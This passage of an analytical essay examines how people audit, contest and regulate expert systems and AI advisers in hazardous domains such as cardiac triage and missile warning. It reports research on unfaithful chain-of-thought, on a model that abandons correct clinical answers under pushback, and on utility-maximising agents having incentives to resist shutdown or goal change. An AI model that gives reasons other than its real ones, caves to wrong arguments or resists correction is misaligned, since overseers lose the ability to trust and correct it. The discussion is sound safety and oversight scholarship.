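The infarct alone does not prove that the advice was wrong. If her risk really was 4%, the ward was the better choice, although about one in 25 such patients would have an infarct there. An auditor therefore has to examine the reasoning as well as the result.

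If the program used expected utility, the auditor can look up every number. Suppose the risk was 15% before the program factored in the patient's main complaint. The designers had estimated that chest pain is not the main complaint in 10% of patients with an infarct and 40% of patients without one, so Bayes' rule reduced the risk to 4%. Using sensitivity analysis, the auditor finds that the advice would have been different if the 10% estimate had been above 23%. She checks the hospital's records and finds that the true figure for patients with diabetes is 30%, which gives a risk of 12%, high enough for the program to have recommended a bed in coronary care. The analysis showed her which number to check, but she had to think of diabetes herself, because the diagram had no arrow from diabetes to the symptom.

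A program that counts arguments would have stored the claim that an infarct is unlikely because chest pain is not the main complaint, along with the grounds for it. A cardiologist could easily see that this is a poor argument when the patient has diabetes. It is harder to tell whether the argument caused the mistake. Suppose the normal ST segment was a second argument against an infarct and breathlessness was the only argument for one. Removing the faulty argument leaves one on each side, so the auditor has to find out how the program handles a tie.

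The auditor can trace a decision made with Green and Mehr's tree in a few seconds. The ST segment was normal and chest pain was not the main complaint, so the patient was assigned to an ordinary bed at the second question. The designers could add a question about diabetes, but they would then have to test the longer tree on other patients.

A language model might write that the patient is at low risk because her tracing is normal and her breathlessness suggests a lung problem. The auditor cannot assume that these reasons produced the advice. She can run the case again with chest pain as the main complaint, several times if the answers vary. If the advice never changes, the main complaint probably made no difference. These tests can show the auditor which facts matter, but the model has no stored premise for her to correct. She could add an instruction about diabetes, but would then have to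 check what else it changed.

| Method | Can an auditor find the cause? | Can somebody correct one premise? | Can the user overrule the advice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Yes, if it is a number in the model; a missing factor is harder to find | Yes, and the program recalculates the result | Only if the display shows what would reverse the advice |
| Arguments | Yes, if it is a stored argument, but its effect depends on the rule for combining arguments | Yes, by removing or attacking the argument | Often, if the list is short |
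| Short tree | Yes, almost immediately | Yes, but a changed question affects every patient who reaches it | Usually, because the user can check two or three answers at the bedside |
| Language model | Sometimes, by repeated tests; the stated reasons may not be the real ones | In a single case, by objecting; a general correction may have side effects | The user can reject the answer, but checking the reasons takes time |

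The answers in the first two columns follow from how each method works, but those in the last column depend at least as much on the display, the workload and the hospital's rules as on the method.

### When the right to overrule exists only on paper

David Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), considered an imaginary expert system that gathers data through its user and then offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle can override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods thought such users might always find grounds for rejecting the advice, or might never override it because the consequences for them would be too serious if they were wrong. For example, a junior doctor who overrules a program and loses a patient has much more to explain than one who followed its advice.

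Woods also asked how users would keep the skill needed to recognise a bad solution once they stopped working out their own. According to *From model failure to system harm*, recent work on oversight has similarly concluded that a clinician's presence is not enough. The clinician also needs the knowledge to judge the advice, enough attention to do so, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene. Readable arguments can help with knowledge and perhaps attention, but authority and opportunity depend on the hospital.

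The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort. If a hospital lets doctors accept advice with one click but requires a written justification to reject it, it should expect them to reject it too rarely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports conflicting findings on whether time pressure makes people more deferential, so the effect may depend on the task.

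### Do readable reasons help people catch mistakes?

In 1990, J. E. Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford, reviewed a report on the benefits and risks of knowledge-based systems. Some of these systems could display their chain of reasoning, but Nicholls predicted that few users would be able to evaluate it. He thought the display would reinforce "the apparent correctness of the system, rather than its fallibility". If he was right, showing users a system's reasoning could reduce human control.

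To test this, researchers have to count two kinds of mistake. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Relying on advice appropriately means being able to tell correct advice from wrong advice and acting accordingly. Average accuracy does not measure this ability, because if a program is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will improve their average.

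In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. A language model gave advice on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also read a written explanation of the advice. With explanations, people followed correct advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%, but they overruled wrong advice no more often (37.7%, compared with 40.0% without explanations). Their decisions improved because they agreed more with a model that was usually right. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, so its members would have done better to accept all the advice.

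Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. But the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not indicate correctness, and both verdicts came from the same language model. People seem to have treated the two as independent confirmation. This is the same double-counting problem as in Fred Smith's case, except that here the user does the double counting. A doctor who reads several arguments drawn from the same theory could make the same mistake.

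Across all the cars, showing the separate verdicts made people follow correct advice 4.9 percentage points more often and overrule wrong advice 6.1 points less often. On these figures, the display improves decisions only where the program is right more than about 55% of the time. A program that is right 90% of the time overall may fall below that level for rare diseases, so a display that improves decisions on average could still make decisions about those diseases worse.

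Doctors, whose decisions carry higher stakes than those of car buyers, are also susceptible to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which may have made the radiologists too trusting.

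*From model failure to system harm* reports on a randomised study of 457 clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from this effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites the same study and another in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

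Sources that the user can check are more useful but have a similar danger. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites medical texts. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then read CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

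The physicians' judgments of the sources were informative. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But when the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, physicians who saw support in the sources gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw none. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources, so the questions may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that checking sources can mislead physicians when the sources seem to support a wrong answer, even though the check is usually reliable.

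In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use evidence and explanations together. Their 208 participants judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and could open the documents each verdict was based on. Most found the documents more useful than any other source of information. Participants who also had a written explanation used the documents less, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. An explanation, particularly a good one, can therefore discourage people from looking at the evidence.

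These results mostly support Nicholls. Explanations tend to increase agreement, with little sign that they help people detect errors. But not all of the results count against Fox, because his arguments include facts about the patient. A nurse can check at the bedside whether chest pain is the main complaint, though she may not be able to judge the general claim that infarcts usually cause chest pain. A program could display the facts and the general claims separately and ask the user to confirm the facts, while specialists review the general claims before anyone uses the program.

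### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical change is to show the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. Researchers call this evaluative AI, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with the usual "recommend and defend" approach. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose basing evaluative AI on formal argumentation. Most of Fox's programs, including TADS, follow the usual approach, because they also recommend an option.

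*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 290 people. Participants looked at 16 words and decided whether a given theme was present. Some had no help, some got a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The researchers measured how well people told real themes from false ones and how much evidence they needed before saying yes.

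Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who got a recommendation said yes on less evidence than people without help, and the shift was largest in the group that also got an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence to say yes as those without help. Knowing more about the task did not prevent the shift. In a hospital, saying yes on less evidence could mean more needless operations or fewer missed cancers, depending on what the doctor is asked to confirm.

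Participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when they explored the evidence, compared with 28.9 seconds when they received only a recommendation. A clinic planning cancer treatment can spare the extra time, but a team treating a patient in cardiac arrest cannot, so a clear recommendation may be worth the risk of over-reliance in that case. The experiment used word puzzles and members of the public, so the size of the effect on doctors is unknown.

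### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

All of this assumes that the displayed reasons are the ones that produced the advice. Kakas, Michael and Dietz (2024), in *Computational argumentation*, introduce work by Albini and colleagues on "descriptive accuracy", which requires an explanation to correspond to the inner working of the system it explains. A tree has this property because the path through its questions is the whole decision process. A program that counts stored arguments has it if the program also shows how it counts them. Text generated from an expected utility calculation has it to the extent that the program selects the factors that were decisive.

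Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, which it does not do automatically. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises the early evidence. Turpin and colleagues added hints to the question that pointed to a wrong answer, or changed the order of the multiple-choice options. These changes influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In a hospital, a referral letter that says "probably anxiety" might influence a model in the same way, while the model's stated reasons refer only to the heart tracing.

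Lanham and colleagues tried other tests. In one, they inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was probably not relying on that reasoning. They found that faithfulness varied between models and tasks.

More recent models still vary widely in faithfulness. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models with public weights and found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Such figures also depend on the test, as the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) indicates, so a hospital should not read 89.9% as the chance that a particular explanation is true.

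An auditor can still test explanations one at a time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a method similar to our auditor's. The tester changes the question to alter the factor that the model called decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies it should. The same test can serve as a training target. However, each test requires at least one more run of the model, and a doctor with an urgent patient will not have time for a series of tests.

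Advice can be wrong even when the argument stored for it is perfectly faithful. The argument about chest pain was faithful, because it helped send the patient with diabetes to the ward. Faithfulness lets an auditor find the faulty premise afterwards, but to overrule the advice beforehand, somebody has to know that the premise is faulty.

### Systems that people can contest

If people judge advice poorly by reading about it, they may do better when they can argue with the program and change its reasoning. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, argue that when somebody successfully raises a problem, an AI system should be able to revise how it makes decisions. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) likewise describes contestable decisions as open to inspection and revision. Before such systems were called contestable, Girle, Hitchcock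 and colleagues, in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, recommended that programs display their reasoning and let users question or even alter it. They considered practical reasoning so complex and open-ended that computers should support decisions and not make them.

Contesting advice has a clear advantage over only accepting or rejecting it, because the user can add something she knows. The doctor of the patient with diabetes could attack the argument about chest pain, and the program would recalculate. If the advice changed, she would know that this argument had mattered; if not, she could examine the other arguments for choosing the ward. She can challenge an expected utility model in a similar way by replacing 10% with 30%.

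Freedman and colleagues' systems let a user correct an argument in a single case. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) aims for corrections that also apply to later cases, and tests the idea on treatment for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. If a doctor objected to an argument about a patient with diabetes, the next patient with diabetes would then benefit too. But a mistaken objection would also affect later patients, so a hospital would need specialists to review each correction before it applied to other cases.

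Some evidence suggests that clinicians like such tools. *CHORAL* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents interpret data from mental-health patients. Clinicians rated it higher than a single agent for helping them find grounds to challenge its judgment. The ratings do not measure whether clinicians caught more errors.

A program that gives in to every objection is also unsafe. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) tested how the language model GPT-4o responds when a clinician disagrees with it. When the clinician gave reasons for a correct view, the model abandoned its wrong answer in at least 93% of cases. But when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong view, the model abandoned a correct answer in 31% of cases, or 39% if the clinician also claimed professional authority. A doctor who persuades such a model to accept her mistake may then take its agreement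 as independent confirmation.

Formal methods limit this danger. In an expected utility model or an argument graph, a doctor has to identify the premise she disputes, and the advice changes only if that premise matters enough. The program can also record what she changed, so an auditor can later tell her mistakes from the program's. She can still enter a false premise. In a hazardous domain, a reasonable design might therefore use a language model to find and phrase possible objections, while a fixed calculation determines their effect and a person confirms the facts.

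A program is harder to correct when it acts on its own conclusions. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that an agent that maximises a fixed utility function will usually have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, because either would lower its expected utility under its current function. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reply that an agent can have a reason to accept correction if it is uncertain what people want. Suppose a program that controls a drug infusion calculates a 60% chance that raising the dose would do the patient 10 points of good and a 40% chance that it would do 10 points of harm. Raising the dose immediately has an expected utility of 2 points. Letting a doctor who knows the answer stop the program first raises this to 6, because the doctor prevents the harmful cases. This incentive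 disappears if the program is certain that the higher dose is right. It also weakens if the doctor makes mistakes, and in this example the program does better by ignoring a doctor who is wrong more than 40% of the time. A designer who relies on this incentive must therefore ensure that the program remains uncertain and does not underestimate the doctor, or else give people a way to stop it that does not depend on its calculations.

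## Arguments for and against restricting expert systems in hazardous domains

If supervisors often fail to catch wrong advice, one remedy is not to use expert systems for decisions in which a mistake could kill someone. In his 1990 editorial, Fox wrote that concern about catastrophic errors had spread from researchers to British television. He also mentioned calls to restrict "unsupervised or autonomous systems" in safety-critical situations, citing the Boden report.

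### What the Boden report recommended

The Council for Science and Society, a British charity that studied the social effects of technology, published *Benefits and Risks of Knowledge-Based Systems* in 1989. A working party of AI researchers and lay people, chaired by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, wrote the book. Nicholls made his prediction about displayed reasoning in a review of it.

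J. A. G. Hawkins, who reviewed it alongside Nicholls, counted thirteen recommendations, ranging from education to industry standards and codes of practice. A third reviewer, Richard Thomas, mentions a call to consider regulating how people build and use such systems, especially those available to the public. The computer journalist Tebbutt (1988), in *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, adds that the proposals included legislation to ensure that nobody is misled about what a publicly available expert system is. The working party was "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications.

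The strongest warnings concerned programs that act without a person's approval, particularly in the military. *Expert systems present a moral maze* (Tebbutt, 1989) gives the examples of a program that infers that missiles are on their way and one that infers that a nuclear reactor is about to melt down. In both cases, people may have too little time to take in the information. A good expert system, by contrast, assists people and leaves them their autonomy and responsibility.

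Fox was therefore right that the working party worried about unsupervised systems, but neither the reviewers nor Tebbutt mention a proposed ban. Thomas thought the report would have had much more authority if the working party had been able to rule out safety-critical uses. Nicholls found some of the recommendations too tentative, vague or impractical, and feared that people in AI would ignore the warnings in the rush to install new systems. The finding that there were few dangerous uses also applies only to the late 1980s. Thomas accepted it for the time being but recalled asbestos and high-rise flats, whose problems took years to emerge.

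### The case for restriction

Fox thought a catastrophe was worse if nobody could establish its cause. If a hospital cannot find out why a program sent a patient with an infarct to the ward, it cannot correct the fault, and the next such patient faces the same danger. Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA, quotes the software engineer David Parnas on how such programs arise. Their builders work by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they find a case the old rules do not handle. The resulting program's behaviour is usually poorly understood and hard to predict.

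A program can also copy an expert's misjudgement. If a doctor does not know that diabetes can mask the pain of a heart attack, she endangers her own patients, but a program with the same mistake endangers patients in every hospital that uses it. A second opinion is no protection if the second doctor consults the same program. Nicholls thought such errors were subtler than ordinary programming errors. They are also harder to suspect, because designers deliberately make expert systems seem natural and human. The experiments on over-reliance in the previous section suggest that his concern was justified.

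Tebbutt summarises five ways in which, according to the Boden report, an expert system can fail. In the chest-pain case, they might look like this:

- The information is wrong: the heart tracing belongs to another patient.
- A rule is unreliable: the program treats the absence of chest pain as evidence against an infarct, even in patients with diabetes.
- The program and the user give a term different meanings: the doctor enters "previous heart trouble" for palpitations, and the program takes it to mean an infarct.
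- The input is unexpected: a nurse enters a baby's age in months, and the program reads it as years.
- The people affected do not share the program's values: the patient dreads hospital and would accept more risk to avoid a needless stay.

A doctor at the bedside could catch most of these mistakes if she had a few minutes, but a program that acts immediately leaves her no time. Fast programs can also trigger one another. In the working party's example from finance, every trading program tries to sell and none tries to buy, so that the market "would sink like a rock", even though each program might be following its rules correctly.

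Secrecy removes another check. Hawkins points out that the public cannot scrutinise the development of autonomous military systems, where errors have the most serious consequences. Outside specialists therefore cannot find a bad rule before it does harm, and the armed forces cannot easily find it by testing. The working party warned that a battlefield system is too complex, and realistic tests too impractical, for anyone to know whether it works properly "until it is too late".

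### Responsibility and values

Some philosophers object to decisions by computers even when the decisions are good. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* presents the argument that only a moral agent can wrong somebody. On this view, a computer that harms a patient does not wrong her, just as a heart attack would not. The people who build and use the computer may also be hard to blame, a problem that the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) calls the responsibility gap. In the case of the woman with diabetes, the designers could say that doctors should have known about silent heart attacks, the doctor could say that she followed approved advice, and the hospital could say that it relied on the designers and the doctor.

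This is a good reason to settle who will answer for a program before anyone uses it, but a weaker reason to ban it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes responsibility from liability. A law could make the hospital pay for the harm whether or not anyone deserved blame. That would compensate the patient and give the hospital a reason to check the program, though it would not give her anyone to hold morally responsible.

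In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) treats a computer's competence as something to find out by observation. Where decisions are clearly right or wrong, the computer's record is the evidence. If a bettor routinely picks winning horses, it hardly matters that he cannot explain how. Where experts disagree about what is right, the justifications matter more. Moor's example is MYCIN, an early expert system that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics. Specialists accepted 75% of its recommendations in a preliminary evaluation, and a doctor who did not know that record could still ask the program to explain a recommendation.

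Moor also warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". According to a later paper, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, his one firm limit was that computers should never choose human values and goals. The paper disputes that this limit can be kept, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions.

The chest-pain case partly supports both sides. A patient can choose the utilities and leave the arithmetic to the program, which is the division Moor wanted. But if the designers supply only a rule such as "admit above 9%", they have already decided how much worse a missed infarct is than a needless admission. Moor's limit can therefore work only if the program lists its values separately, as an expected utility model does and most simple rules do not.

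### What testing can prove

A record of good decisions is convincing only if it is long enough. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a program fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.99999ⁿ. The regulator needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.99999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600

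The program must therefore complete about 300,000 trials without a failure. A hospital that sees 20 patients with chest pain a day would take 41 years to run that many. A test plan that tolerates one failure needs about 474,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the failure rate.

Even 300,000 trials prove little if their conditions differ from real use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that testers must draw cases at random from realistic conditions and have a correct way to judge each result. Both are difficult in medicine, where patients change over time and the true diagnosis may never be known.

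Aviation shows how regulators deal with the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby put the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure for a critical aircraft system at about one in a billion hours. It would take around 115,000 years to show this by tests alone, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once, so engineers also examine the design. If a system has run for n hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours is about even. But if they were already 95% confident that it contained no faults, the same test would justify expecting about 10n more hours without a failure.

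Fox's demand for soundness therefore has practical value, because a theory that lets engineers predict a program's behaviour also reduces the testing the program needs. The calculation does not justify banning every program that has not completed 300,000 trials. Few doctors could pass such a test, and many kinds of advice do not require a failure rate that low.

### The case against restriction

Restricting a program usually leaves the decision to a person, who can also make mistakes. If real clinics resembled the simulated cases in the TADS trial, withholding the program would lead to potentially harmful decisions in about 12 more of every 100 cases. Hawkins similarly criticized the Boden report for not discussing the disadvantages of failing to adopt the technology, although he had industry in mind.

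Rushby observed in 1988 that people accept a degree of fallibility in humans that they do not accept in machines with serious functions. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who noted that roughly 3,200 people die on German roads each year and thought that even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster. If driverless cars replaced all others, a toll of 320 would still mean about 2,880 fewer deaths a year.

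Under expected utility theory, the option with 320 deaths is better, provided that every death counts equally. But a stricter standard for machines can be reasonable when one hidden fault could affect thousands of people at once. Human errors are more varied, so one doctor can often catch another's. Performing better than a person is therefore a sensible test for a program whose mistakes happen one at a time and can be recovered from, but it is too weak for a program that could cause an irreversible disaster the first time it fails.

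Ordinary software shares many of the risks. Hawkins recalls that in 1980 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare urged American military programmers not to use the language Ada for safety-critical software, because he thought it too complex to verify properly. The Boden report made the same criticism of military expert systems. Ordinary software can also contain untraceable errors. Bloomfield and Rushby mention how difficult it was to prove the failures of Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, which led to miscarriages of justice. According to *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, a NASA paper, expert systems can be verified if developers document the requirements properly.

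It may therefore make more sense to regulate how a program is used than the technique behind it. A law against expert systems could prohibit a program that suggests antibiotics to a doctor while allowing a simple conventional program that launches missiles. Robertson (1997) argues in *Guest Editorial* that whether an expert system creates a safety problem depends on the context, and that occasional errors may be acceptable in a program that supports operators instead of replacing them. Aviation regulators follow a similar principle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that the American regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software separately, because the hazards lie in the software's surroundings.

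The technique still matters because it affects how much anyone can check. In the 1988 report, written long before his work with Bloomfield, Rushby recommended that builders of critical applications abandon expert systems whose rules have no causal model behind them. This might sacrifice little performance where a simpler method is available. He cites a comparison of methods for predicting the severity of hailstorms from radar images. On 453 cases, an expert system scored 0.38 on a measure of skill (higher is better), and a simple weighted formula scored 0.36.

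### Inspection, guarantees and guards

Fox wanted programs for critical decisions to meet the requirements described in earlier sections. They should follow a sound procedure that people can inspect and, where practical, overrule. He preferred this to a ban or unrestricted use. He thought even a clever combination of logic and probability was not enough for "fully autonomous decision making". His own procedure did not fully meet the requirements, because it lacked a general theory of when to commit to a decision, the step that matters most in an unsupervised program.

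Rushby's 1988 report proposes a more modest requirement, a guaranteed limit on how badly a program can perform. In his example, a program that loads cargo aircraft generally does about as well as an experienced quartermaster. Nobody can prove that it always finds the best arrangement, but engineers might be able to prove that it never puts the centre of gravity outside the safe range.

He illustrates such a proof with a small expert system that packs groceries. One rule adds a large item to a bag only if the bag is empty or holds fewer than six large items and nothing else. The heaviest large item weighs 4 pounds, so the bag weighs at most 5 × 4 = 20 pounds before the rule applies and at most 24 afterwards, which is safe. Another rule adds small items to any bag that is not full, and the same reasoning shows that a bag could reach 30 pounds, which is too heavy. The designers must restrict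 that rule or buy stronger bags. They can find this fault without testing the system, though the proof depends on having the right weights.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can reason this way about programs that learn from examples, because their workings are too opaque. Engineers can sometimes guarantee that the conclusions of a program that reasons by logic follow from its premises, but the premises may still be false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose to trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

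Suppose an AI program sets the rate of a drug infusion. A guard could refuse any rate outside the range of 2 to 8 millilitres an hour, however the program chose it. Checking that a rate is within this range is much easier than choosing the best rate. If the program requests 50 millilitres an hour, the patient gets no more than 8. The guard does not help if the right rate for this patient is 3 and the program chooses 7.

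Safeguards can also do harm. Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* describes an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993. Its brakes and spoilers (wing panels that help slow the aircraft) engaged only when sensors registered enough weight on the wheels. The aircraft had landed too fast, so its wings still carried part of its weight, and the system did not engage for much of the runway. Harper thinks the design was correct. No simple rule was safe in those conditions, because braking with the weight unevenly distributed could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway.

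Some guards need AI themselves. For example, a guard that stops a driverless car from hitting pedestrians has to recognise pedestrians, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this recognition is hard to verify. They suggest using several different components to check one another, but warn against assuming that such components fail independently.

Fox, Bloomfield and Rushby agree that testing is not enough, and that people must be able to reconstruct what went wrong. Fox looked for safety in the program's reasoning, while Bloomfield and Rushby look for it mainly in what surrounds the program. The two approaches are compatible for a program that counts stored arguments, but Bloomfield and Rushby think only the second is currently realistic for a large neural network.

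Harper also repeats the advice that several safety engineers gave in an email discussion in 2000. A designer should first try to replace the AI component with something else. If the customer refuses, the designer should isolate the component behind conventional ones or, if that is impossible, withdraw from the project. This advice in effect restricts any hazardous use for which nobody can build an adequate guard.

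### A missile-warning system

Suppose a program analyses satellite data and reports whether enemy missiles are approaching. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that the program detects nearly every attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. In a million days there would be about 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so only about 9% of alarms would signal a real attack.

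If a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, then under the expected utility rule the program should launch only if the probability of an attack is above 100/101, about 99%. It should therefore not launch. Even if its designers cut false alarms to one day in a million, the probability would rise only to 91%. Showing with 95% confidence that they had achieved this rate would take 3 million days without a false alarm, about 8,200 years. Simulations are faster, but they cover only situations somebody has thought of. Tebbutt imagines a satellite that mistakes a flock of birds for missiles.

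The rule also needs an accurate estimate of how likely an attack is. If the designers raised that estimate to 1 in 50 during a crisis, the original program's alarm would imply a 99.5% probability of an attack, and the rule would recommend a launch. No reliable record exists for checking whether 1 in 50 is right. Fox's requirements would let an officer see that the alarm depends on this number and on one satellite, but she might have only a few minutes to look.

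The case for barring the program from launching missiles is very strong, even though people also make mistakes, because a single mistaken launch could kill millions. But banning the warning program could make matters worse, since commanders would learn of an attack later and have less time to check whether it was real. The sensible restriction is to let the program report incoming missiles but not launch any.

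A guard for this purpose can be simple, because it does not have to decide whether the missiles are real. Engineers can leave the warning program unconnected to the weapons, so that people must authorise any launch. These people may still trust the alarm too much, so they should also have to check a separate source, such as radar. If radar and satellite each independently gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000, both would do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. But the same flock of birds might fool both. All these precautions are just as necessary if the warning program is ordinary software.

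### A family doctor's diagnostic aid

Suppose a program suggests possible diagnoses to a family doctor and advises whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The doctor makes the decision, usually has time to think, and can see the patient again next week. Specialists eventually establish many of the diagnoses, so the program can build the kind of record Moor had in mind.

Suppose 10,000 patients have symptoms that might indicate cancer, and 100 of them have it. Without the program, doctors refer 70 of the 100. With it, they refer 15 whom they would have missed, but its advice leads them not to refer 5 whom they would have referred, so the total rises to 80. Under a ban, ten fewer patients with cancer would get a timely referral. A trial would need about 290 patients with cancer in each group, or 29,000 patients per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A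 national health service could run a trial that large. The researchers would also have to count needless referrals, since a program that referred everybody would find all 100 cancers.

The trial would probably not reveal a fault that harms 1 patient in 100,000. If doctors then used the program in 100 million consultations a year, the fault would harm about 1,000 people each year. Bloomfield and Rushby make the general point that minor risks can become intolerable on a vast scale. The health service would therefore need to keep checking the program after the trial. Fox's stored arguments would help it find out why a particular patient did not get a referral.

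A guard cannot check whether a patient has cancer, because a component that could do so would itself be a diagnostic program. But it can limit the program's advice, for example by allowing recommendations for a referral but never against one. This might save most of the 5 patients the program would otherwise have harmed, though some doctors might take the lack of a recommendation as reassurance. It would also lead to more needless referrals.

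The arguments for a ban are weak here, but they become stronger if no doctor is involved. Tebbutt imagined a home computer that diagnoses an illness and prints the prescription. A clinic could also use a diagnostic program to decide which callers get an appointment. In either case, a patient whose cancer the program missed might never see anyone who could notice the mistake.

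## Restrictions in force

By the end of 2026, most governments and standards bodies had restricted expert systems in hazardous work without banning them. They had limited particular techniques, uses or degrees of autonomy, or regulated software more strictly when its users cannot check it.

| Rule | What it limits | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | AI techniques in safety functions | Engineers whose customers or regulators require the standard | Standard |
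| US rules on clinical software | Software whose advice a professional cannot check | Makers of clinical software for the American market | Law, with non-binding guidance |
| EU AI Act | AI in listed high-risk uses | Organisations that supply or use AI in the EU | Law, but the high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Statements on nuclear weapons | Decisions without human control | The governments that made them | Pledge |
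| British nuclear licensing | Anything that affects safety on a nuclear site | Site operators | Law, applied case by case |

### Advice against a technique

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as cutting off the feed to a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It grades these functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function may fail once in every 10 to 100 times it is needed, and a SIL 2 function once in every 100 to 1,000. Suppose the pressure gets too high once a year, and the reactor explodes if the cut-off fails. An owner who wants less than one explosion a century needs at least SIL 2.

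According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition recommends against AI above SIL 1 and gives no advice either way at SIL 1. Developers may still use AI above SIL 1, but they should give their reasons in the safety plan and agree them with the assessor. The advice may apply only to AI that corrects faults in a running system, since that is what the entry in the standard concerns. Another part of the standard describes AI as an efficient way to support supervisory actions.

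IEC 61508 binds only those whose regulators, contracts or customers require it, and there is little evidence of how much its advice on AI has changed practice. The engineer found no mention of AI in the separate standard for cars, so in theory the advice in IEC 61508 applied to cars, yet carmakers seemed to be using AI widely. Developers can also keep AI out of the safety function altogether. In the arrangement Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, an AI program could set the reactor's temperature while a conventional cut-off protects against its mistakes.

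A single entry for AI applies equally to a large neural network and to a program with twenty stored rules, although an engineer can read those rules in a few minutes. The next edition will probably separate the two. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1* includes a draft of the edition's scope, which refers to three classes of AI software. Roughly, engineers can develop class I software with existing safety methods, class II needs additional methods, and nobody knows of adequate methods for class III. The draft covers class I and, with extra requirements, class II. For class III, it states only that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs the software.

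A small rule-based program would probably belong to class I, and a large language model to class III. The restriction would then depend less on whether a program counts as AI and more on whether engineers can verify it, which is close to Fox's demand for soundness. The restriction would not include his other demand, that people be able to overrule the program. The draft allows a person to be part of a safety system but does not cover human factors in detail.

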